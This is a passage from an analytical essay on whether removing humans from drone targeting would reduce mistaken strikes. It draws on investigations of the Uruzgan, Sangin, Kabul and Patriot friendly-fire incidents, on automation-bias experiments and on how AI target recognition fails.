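Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army investigation, concluded that the Predator crew wanted to strike and that this skewed their reports. One of his investigators pointed to 13 passages in the transcript where the crew had altered the screeners' assessments. The Air Force then did its own review and acknowledged faulty communication, but found no inappropriate bias toward using force.

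Gregory sees merit in both positions. He thinks the crew took up a story that others had started and made it more convincing. The timing supports him, because the air controller was already looking for grounds to attack while the gunship was still overhead. McHale also blamed the command posts. General McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

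Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the crew should have seen. The Army has not released the Predator's video, the public file has no interview with the camera operator, and the investigators knew from the start that the passengers were civilians.

### Sangin, April 2011

Fourteen months later, a Predator crew killed two Americans, although US troops were only a few hundred yards from the target. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs the strike from a 381-page Pentagon report and interviews.

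On April 6, 2011, insurgents ambushed Marines who were searching a road in the Sangin valley for buried bombs. The Marines reported gunfire at 8:20 a.m., and a Predator drone was overhead seven minutes later. At 8:41 its pilot, in Nevada, saw muzzle flashes from three figures lying in a poppy field. Thirty-one seconds later, Marine officers at a base 12 miles away told him to prepare to fire, and they authorized the strike at 8:49. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

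This mistake required two errors at once, one of them about the direction of the shots. An analyst in Indiana, watching the same video, typed that the three figures were friendly and were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. He later withdrew the word "friendly" and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he remained sure of the direction. His messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California, who thought the shots were going east. They asked him to check again and did not tell the pilot. The analyst could not hear the radio traffic, so he did not know a strike was imminent.

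The other error was in the Marines' reported position. Their lieutenant said all his men were within 50 yards of the road, but some were more than 200 yards away. Smith and Rast's group had moved farther west because walls blocked the way to their assigned positions. One sergeant had radioed his group's coordinates when the shooting started, but the investigation found that inaccurate reports from two sergeants had misled the lieutenant.

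The officers identified the target by the number of a nearby building, and the lieutenant warned his men to take cover. The missile was seconds from impact when a corporal found the building on his map and realized that it was behind them. To steer the missile away, the crew in Nevada would have had to get word from him, through the lieutenant and the base, within those few seconds.

The investigating officer put much of the blame on the lieutenant, who could have called off the strike at any time before the pilot fired. He also thought the analysts should have pressed their doubts harder. The analysts answered that they had been trained not to interfere when US troops were in danger, unless they saw women, children or a possible war crime. The Marine battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures to keep analysts' comments from delaying strikes. That change made sense for troops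 under heavy fire, but the lieutenant said the shooting had mostly died down before the missile hit.

The pilot watched the recording afterward and could see that the flashes pointed away from the road. He could not understand how he had seen the opposite. The video had shown their direction clearly enough, so a better camera might not have helped him.

### Kabul, August 2021

The public knows less about the Kabul strike because the Air Force inspector general's full report is classified, but the basic course of events is clear. On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport. The US military then received intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla (Khan, 2023, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*). On August 29, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they took for an Islamic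 State compound and began to follow the car.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. A US strike cell in Qatar followed him for eight hours and interpreted his errands as preparations for an attack. The Intercept (2021) reported that analysts treated his picking up a laptop bag as suspicious and mistook a package in the car for explosives. At 4:53 p.m., after he parked in the courtyard of his home, a drone crew fired one missile. It killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two.

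The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes (Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021)). Janes quoted his view that the mistake was to connect the original intelligence, which he did not fault, to that particular house and car. Everything Ahmadi did afterward seemed to confirm the connection.

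The last known chance to stop the strike came about two minutes before launch, when the video showed a blurry image of at least one child in the courtyard. Nobody in the strike cell noticed, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The team still had time to hold fire but was looking for a bomber who might drive off at any moment. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, who led the investigation, recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during missions, and a review of how units check for civilians before a strike.

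Analysts reported within minutes that the missile might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had concluded that at least three children were dead. Military officials were still telling the public that they had no indications of civilian deaths, according to New York Times findings reported by Truthout.

Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, because time was short and the threat was high. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* rejects that limit and argues that the case raises questions about the whole drone program. The critics have a good point about confirmation bias, since the Uruzgan crew made the same kind of error during hours of watching, with a ground commander who was willing to wait. The threat at the airport may explain why the strike cell hurried, but not why it saw a laptop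 bag as evidence.

### When the pilot is on board

Crewed aircraft have also made mistakes like these, which suggests that distance is not the main problem. On March 18, 2019, a US F-15E jet bombed a crowd near Baghuz, in eastern Syria, and then the survivors. A secret US strike cell had ordered the attack, according to The New York Times. At an air operations center in Qatar, an analyst watching drone video of the scene typed "Who dropped that?", according to GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*.

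The newspaper reported that dozens of the dead were civilians. A military investigation in 2022 counted 52 fighters and four civilians and found no violation of the law of war. If the military is right, the aircrew mostly hit the people they meant to hit, but if the newspaper is right, they killed dozens of people whom observers in another country had recognized as civilians on a drone's video. Either way, having a pilot on board did not provide an independent check on the order. Gregory notes that F-15E crews fly so fast that they depend entirely on their sensors to identify targets, so they may see no more of the ground than a drone crew does.

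A strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009 is a clearer example, because the pilots did have doubts. The Taliban had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a river, and villagers came to collect the fuel. The crews of two US F-15s saw the crowd and suggested flying low to scatter it. A German commander overruled them and declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although his base was 10 kilometers away. The bombs killed an estimated 60 to more than 140 civilians.

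The Uruzgan strike gives only limited support to the idea that crews should be near their targets. The Kiowa crews who saw the bright clothing were flying low and slowly, but they were also free to stop firing. The pilots at Kunduz saw civilians too, but accepted the ground commander's decision.

### A narrow view and a slow link

Removing the people might help with some causes of these mistakes and make others worse, and some of these inferences are safer than others.

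Drone crews compare their camera's view to looking through a soda straw. The standard camera on older Predators produced a picture 512 pixels wide, according to CorpWatch. If the picture covers 50 meters of road, enough for three vehicles close together, each pixel covers about 10 centimeters, so an adult's shoulders span four or five pixels and a small child's about three. If the operator zooms in to 10 meters, the child's shoulders span about 14 pixels, but the other two vehicles may be out of view.

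Video also has to be compressed to fit through a satellite link, which on early Predators carried only one to three megabits per second. An autonomous drone can analyze images on board before any compression, and compare every frame without getting tired. The advantage of using uncompressed images is the safest inference in favor of removing the crew, because it follows from how the link works. But onboard analysis would not have revealed women who stayed inside a vehicle, which one of the Predator crew thought might have happened at Uruzgan.

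Autonomy also limits what a drone can take into account, because its software detects only what its designers have programmed or trained it to find. A program that recognizes trucks and rifles may not register that a group has stopped to pray, or that nobody runs away after an explosion. People misread the prayers at Uruzgan, but the silence and stillness after the strike made the crew reconsider.

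Slow communication between people seems to have done far more harm than the satellite delay that Gubrud described, which is not listed in the published accounts as a cause of any of the three strikes. At Sangin, the analyst and his colleagues in California were still arguing about the direction of the shots when the officers authorized the missile.

An autonomous drone could make such mistakes more likely because it would not have to wait for people to resolve a disagreement. At Uruzgan, more than three hours passed between the first report of children and the attack, and the error became easier to recognize during that time as the vehicles kept driving farther away. A drone that attacked as soon as it matched a convoy to a stored description might have struck before the lawyer at Kandahar was in the room.

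### Reports that pass through several teams

At Uruzgan, the screeners' warning had to pass through the Nevada crew, the air controller and the ground commander, and each could weaken it without lying. Suppose that when children are present, screeners notice them 60 percent of the time, and each of the three handovers preserves the warning 80 percent of the time. The warning would then stop the strike in only about 31 percent of the cases where children are present (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

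If software on the drone both recognized children and decided whether to fire, there would be no handovers. In this invented example, the software would do better than the whole chain of people if it noticed children more than 31 percent of the time, even though the screeners noticed them twice as often as that. This advantage of autonomy applies best to mistakes like those at Uruzgan and Sangin, where someone had the right information but it did not reach the person deciding.

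Autonomy would not help when the error is made before launch. In Kabul, the error was linking a general warning about a white Corolla to one car, and an autonomous drone sent after that car could have killed the same family. If the lieutenant at Sangin had marked a strip along the road as the only place with friendly forces, a drone programmed to avoid that strip would have treated the men in the poppy field as permitted targets. Transmitters carried by the Marines could have prevented this, but they would have helped a human pilot too.

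Removing the teams would also remove the people who had doubts. At Uruzgan, screeners, a lawyer and a battle captain all questioned the threat but failed to stop the strike. The records leave out most of the occasions on which people like them succeeded, because strikes that never happen are rarely investigated at length. These cases therefore don't show that such people usually make no difference.

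### Ambiguous behavior

The Americans at Uruzgan had little direct evidence that the vehicles were hostile. They had a possible rifle or two, a group of men, a change of direction and a stop for morning prayers. When passengers got out unarmed, the Predator crew assumed they had left their weapons inside. The crew called them "military-age males," or MAMs, a term McHale wanted the military to abandon because it had come to imply hostility.

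Holder thinks the rules of engagement encouraged this. Troops could attack in self-defense if they identified hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, and since 2005 the US definition had stated that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate." He thinks the crew focused on finding weapons and movements that would make a strike permissible, and never seriously asked whether the passengers were civilians. He acknowledges that a single case can't show how common this is. His argument also has to account for the lawyer at Kandahar, who considered the same rules and advised against a strike. But the lawyer later told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout, which suggests that the definition was broad.

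Software with a fixed threshold would not have identified weapons through wishful thinking. The air controller hoped the crew would spot a mortar or something similarly large, but they never did. A program that required a heavy weapon before attacking would not have attacked the vehicles. It would also have correctly calculated the vehicles' distance and direction, which the people involved disagreed about. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated three hours. A colonel at Bagram pressed for a strike because he believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod, although an icon on the video showed which way they were going.

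These are plausible reasons to expect fewer such mistakes, but they depend on what people put into the program. A unit that feared encirclement might choose a lower threshold, such as three vehicles carrying armed men within 15 kilometers of friendly troops, and the program could then misidentify the same families without delay. Sangin would be difficult for almost any fixed rule because the three men really were armed, firing, and close to an ambush.

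Much of the benefit is also available with people still in the loop. Software could show everyone the distance from the vehicles to the troops, or keep any report of children on the screen. Lewis's 2018 report for CNA recommends using machine learning in this way, to improve analysis of normal civilian activity and estimates of harm to bystanders.

### Nobody close enough to check

In the Uruzgan case, the officers at Kandahar saw that the most direct way to resolve the uncertainty was to stop the vehicles and look inside. Taking people out of the loop would not make such a check more likely. A small drone could fly closer than a crewed helicopter because its loss would matter less, and it might get a better picture. But it can't question a driver, and a drone with a single warhead can't continue its inspection after it attacks.

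An autonomous drone with several missiles could be programmed to look again after each shot. To do what the Kiowa crews did, it would have to treat colorful clothing, or people standing still with their hands up, as evidence that the original identification was wrong. Designers could include some such signs if they thought of them in advance. The strike in Zaporizhzhia, which had no radio link and nobody watching, shows that at least one military has been willing to use drones with no one to notice these signs. Removing the remaining people would probably make mistaken identifications harder to catch.

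The people with the best grounds for doubt in these cases often had no power to act on it. The screeners in Florida could not stop the attack at Uruzgan, the analyst in Indiana could not reach the pilot at Sangin, and the F-15 crews at Kunduz deferred to a commander on the ground. One remedy that requires no autonomy is to let any of them halt a strike directly. In the three-handover example, that would raise the share of strikes stopped from 31 to 60 percent, even if no one became better at spotting mistakes. It would also needlessly delay more strikes while troops were under fire, which is why the battalion at Sangin had tried to keep the analysts out of the conversation.

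## Whether people who approve or supervise strikes catch the machine's errors

People made the original mistake at Uruzgan, Sangin and Kabul. When software proposes the target, the job of the person approving or supervising the attack is instead to notice when the software is wrong. Scharre's argument for keeping a person as a fail-safe depends heavily on how well people do this.

The best-documented failures are two friendly-fire shootdowns by the Patriot air defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first, a crew approved the attack on a British jet. Ten days later, a Patriot system that could fire by itself destroyed a US Navy jet under another crew's supervision.

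### The British Tornado

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. Their equipment sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defense.

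The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognize false alarms.

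Several other things had gone wrong by then. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power with no warning to its crew. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring unit.

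American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The approval step worked as the Army had designed it but did not catch the error. The crew had little to check the software against, since the symbol and the missing reply both indicated a missile.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready." John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the Army's research into its crews' vigilance.

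On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. A US radar plane tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot units near Karbala also tracked them, but listed them as unknown and did not match them to the radar plane's report. Lewis's 2018 report for CNA says the system then misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator had not been following the information that identified the jets as friendly, and ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot.

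Hawley describes the machine's error differently, though like Scharre he attributes the shootdown to a false missile track and an order that nobody meant as a command to fire. The officer directing the battalion's fire had said only, "Bring your launchers to ready." The interceptor uses its own seeker for the final approach, and the seeker detected the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

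Whichever account is right, a person enabled the launchers and the software carried out the attack. The standby rule was meant to add human judgment, but it left people only one order to give, and that order could start an attack before anyone had looked at the target.

Involving more people did not prevent the mistake. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among operators at three sites is only slightly better evidence than one operator's judgment if they are all looking at similar screens.

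### What the reviews blamed and what changed

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticized that training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, put more of the blame on the system. The equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many prewar exercises. Air defense units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone." The Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

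With those numbers, even software that mistook only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile would have produced about eight false alarms over the war, and nearly half of its missile warnings would have been wrong. An operator who knew that would want to check every track before firing. But according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had let some of the skills crews needed to track aircraft atrophy.

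Hawley traces the problem to Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly jet. The Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from that system. After the Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

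After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorization, so the order effectively ended the Patriot's role in the war. Patriot units launched no more interceptors, and Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that they needed to stop.

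The longer-term reforms had mixed results. Hawley's laboratory recommended redesigning the automation so that operators could control it effectively, and reconsidering how much expertise crews need, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, that operators still moved on before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

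Friendly fire in air defense has continued. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the cruiser fired at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody died. The ship uses a different system from Patriot, so the incident does not show whether the Patriot reforms worked.

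The Patriot cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does, because the public summaries do not include the number of false alarms that crews correctly ignored. Experiments can measure a failure rate, although under much more artificial conditions.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss something because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. A common example is the crew of the Vincennes, who disregarded what their ship's computers showed.

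Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow worthless advice. They told volunteers that the task simulated drone warfare and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteers saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

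| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Making it less humanlike had only a small effect. Online participants changed their identification in 65 percent of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that answered in text.

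Describing these results as "overtrust" relies partly on information the volunteers lacked. Nobody told them that the advice was random or which answers had been right. Those who changed their answer had initially been only about 50 percent confident in it. Someone that unsure could sensibly defer to an adviser they believed was better at the task, and the online volunteers did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. If the robot had been right 95 percent of the time, the same deference would have saved simulated lives. The task also tested memory for images that had disappeared, and Holbrook and colleagues say it does not resemble real military procedures.

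Horowitz and Kahn, the former Pentagon officials, used a task that people could check in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which a journal published the following year. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten or seven seconds to look at an aircraft and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

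People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator worse at supervising it, but the survey compared different people and did not measure how more training would affect the same person.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds where the AI gave advice, the cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

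Those percentages overstate how well both groups did, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rate estimated with the researchers' statistical model was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These estimates are more useful to a military deciding how much protection an approver provides.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their count of 1,592 is close to the expected total of all easier rounds with AI advice. With 702 people doing five easier rounds each and receiving advice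 in about 45 percent of them, that total would be roughly 1,580.

The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the study cannot prove it. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, about the same as guessing. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI and still found a difference. The cadets were also more willing to change an answer when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, as a good supervisor should be. But none of the cadets was tired, under fire or responsible for a real aircraft.

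The large gap between the two sets of results probably has a lot to do with whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's volunteers could compare it only with a fading memory, while the cadets had a picture and a guide. (The rates are not strictly comparable, because Holbrook's cover only rounds where the robot disagreed.) The crew that shot down the Tornado was like Holbrook's volunteers in having little to check the advice against. The operators who shot down the F/A-18 could have checked a report that the jet was friendly, but they did not look at it.

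Better software may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong in ten of every 100 recommendations and its operator catches six of those errors, leaving four. A better program is wrong in only two of every 100, but its operator pays little attention and catches one error in ten, leaving an average of 1.8. The better program is still safer, although its operator prevents very few errors.

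### One person, many drones

Supervisors may not have enough time to catch an error. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether someone overseeing several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She cited Ukraine as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes.

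One person supervising many drones can run out of time to check their targets properly. Suppose each drone carries several missiles and proposes a target every ten minutes on average, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking the targets from five drones takes 15 minutes of every hour. With 20 drones it takes the whole hour, and with 40 the supervisor would have only 15 seconds for each target.

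When an operator falls behind, drones that need approval leave their proposed attacks waiting in a queue, and some targets escape. Drones that attack unless someone cancels go ahead without anyone having checked the target.

Suppose that, in the second arrangement, a drone attacks 30 seconds after proposing a target. The supervisor has to start checking immediately and cannot properly check a proposal that arrives during another check. If proposals arrive at random, the share that gets a full check is 1 / (1 + n/20), where n is the number of drones. Suppose also that a full check catches 60 percent of wrong targets.

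| Drones per supervisor | Targets proposed per hour | Targets fully checked | Wrong targets stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 80% | 48% |
| 10 | 60 | 67% | 40% |
| 20 | 120 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 240 | 33% | 20% |

With 20 drones, the supervisor would be idle for half the hour and still miss half the targets, because the proposals come in bunches. A commander who judged the workload by how busy the supervisor looked could easily assign too many drones. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the fortieth check of the hour is as careful as the first.

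Supervisors also struggle to stay vigilant when a system rarely needs their attention. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to sustain that vigilance. Giving each supervisor fewer drones would leave more time for each check, but it would not solve the vigilance problem and might make the boredom worse.

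### AI-assisted strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Similar pressures apply when decision-support software recommends targets for people to attack with ordinary weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and they treat decision support separately from autonomous weapons. The best-known US cases concern decision support. Neither the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria nor the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved an autonomous weapon.

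On February 2, 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets and that people checked its results. One of the raids killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student. Press accounts have called him the first acknowledged civilian killed in an AI-assisted airstrike. Software did help choose targets for the operation, but this does not establish that it picked the target of the strike that killed him, or that it made an error that a person then missed.

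AI's part in the Minab strike is more disputed. The airstrike hit a school early in the 2026 war with Iran and killed about 170 civilians, most of them children. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, relying heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Central Command said people made the final decisions. Critics suspect that AI helped put the school on the target list, or that the strikes came too fast for anyone to notice the mistake. In March, authorities were looking into whether AI had been involved.

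Maven's use in the war does not prove either suspicion. If an old database listed the building as military, for example, a human planner could have made the same mistake. If software did recommend the school, the person approving the strike would have had a chance to catch the error only if they could see more than coordinates and a label, such as a recent photograph showing a playground.

The pace is still a reasonable concern. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an Army unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Working for 24 hours, 20 people could give each of 1,000 targets about 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each one 48 hours. The Iran campaign may have had far more staff, and planners can study fixed targets before a war begins. But much of the saving in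 labor comes from removing people who might have noticed an error, even if somebody still approves every strike.

People sometimes catch the machine's errors. Sources told CNN that in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report written partly with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for Iran's nuclear weapons program. The US military already had planes in the air for an operation to intercept the ship when further investigation showed that the report was wrong.

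Sometimes a military chooses to accept a machine's errors. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If so, training individual officers to resist automation bias would not have changed much, because they would have been applying the policy correctly.

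### Improve supervision or do without it?

One response to this evidence is to improve supervision. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only when they ask. These measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The West Point results suggest that training may help. The experiments also suggest giving approvers evidence that does not come from the software they are checking.

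The other response is that a weak check catches few errors, so removing it adds few wrong strikes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. Removing an approver who catches 80 percent of the errors adds 16 wrong strikes, but removing one who catches 10 percent adds only two. Hawley comes close to this view when he writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. He accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass of incoming missiles, where people would be overwhelmed, but he thinks the Army used it imprudently in Iraq and does not conclude that people should leave the loop in general.

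His distinction is a sensible way to choose between the two responses. Armed forces can give better evidence and training to someone who has a clear picture of a parked truck and ten minutes to decide. But a person with 30 seconds and only the software's label may be little more than someone to blame. Armed forces should not count that person as a safeguard when they estimate how safe a drone is, though this doesn't mean the drone is safe enough without a safeguard.

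People can also respond after a failure, which a count of the errors approvers catch leaves out. The Patriot crews stopped neither mistake, but within two weeks of the first, the Air Force had taken away their authority to fire. This response didn't depend on a person approving every launch, but people did have to find out quickly what the missiles had hit, which is much harder when a drone attacks beyond radio range and nobody is watching.

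## Whether automated target identification can be shown to be reliable

A drone with no human in the loop attacks whatever its software labels as a target, so its safety depends on how often those labels are right. A military has to find that out before launch, because there may be nobody monitoring the drone afterward.

### From image to label to attack

The drone in the earlier example searches a road for missile launchers with a camera that takes many pictures a second. Recognition software scans each picture, draws a box around anything that resembles a known type of object, and gives the box a label, such as "launcher," and a confidence score. The drone ignores boxes that score below a threshold its programmers chose. If the score stays above the threshold for several pictures in a row, and the object is inside the permitted area, the drone steers into it.

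To build software like this, people mark the launchers in thousands of pictures instead of writing a description of a launcher, and a training program adjusts the software until its labels mostly match theirs. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at West Point, compares this to how a small child calls every truck a car at first and learns to tell models apart after seeing more of them. It adds that algorithms can recognize objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

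Image-recognition software works badly when the images it learns from are labeled carelessly. Project Maven, which led to the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision to drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that its managers first used volunteers from the armed services to label the images. The volunteers were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. A US intelligence agency now has a $700 million contract just for labeling.

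Software can miss a target or raise a false alarm. If the drone misses a launcher, the launcher may later fire on somebody, but the drone harms no one. A false alarm can send the drone into a civilian truck. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls for a high detection rate, an adequate false alarm rate, and alerts to users when the software is unsure. A drone without a radio link can't alert anyone, so it can respond to low confidence only by holding fire, which protects civilians only if the confidence scores are roughly right.

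### How the labels go wrong

An experimental program's confidence scores were far higher than its accuracy in a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article. The Air Force had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then tested it on data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Simpson said. A confidence threshold would have stopped few of those errors.

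Maven had the same problem in the field. According to Manson, its algorithms became good enough in deserts, but in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine they could not recognize objects in snow or tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent and began to recover after vendors retrained the algorithms on new images, but this took time.

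Most of these failures seem to have been misses. In an autonomous drone, they would more often have prevented an attack than caused a wrong one. The destroyed tanks are an exception, because a drone might dive at a wreck while medics were pulling out the crew.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that targeting software can become less accurate as a conflict goes on, for example because an army changes its uniforms. An enemy can also make such changes to defeat the software, as with camouflage, which mostly causes it to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

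Decoys produce false alarms. Attacking an inflatable launcher in an empty field wastes one drone, but attacking the same decoy beside a clinic could kill patients. The decoy might fool a human crew too, although a crew could question why a launcher would be parked beside a clinic.

Some civilian objects look military by accident. From above, a truck carrying long pipes under a tarpaulin may look much like a launcher. Engineers can add pipe trucks to the training images, but only after somebody has thought of them or the software has mistaken one for a launcher.

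Better recognition does not stop a drone from attacking a correctly identified tank that it should not attack. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, so a drone could recognize a T-72 and destroy one from its own side. It could also attack an enemy tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

In Minab, Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school on a site that had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school, Air Force Times reports. An autonomous drone sent to the same coordinates to hit a military building could have hit the school too, even with excellent vision.

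More automation might have prevented that mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to check target lists automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person for review. The same check would be useful before an autonomous drone takes off, provided somebody reviews the anomalies.

### Why most attacks can be wrong when targets are rare

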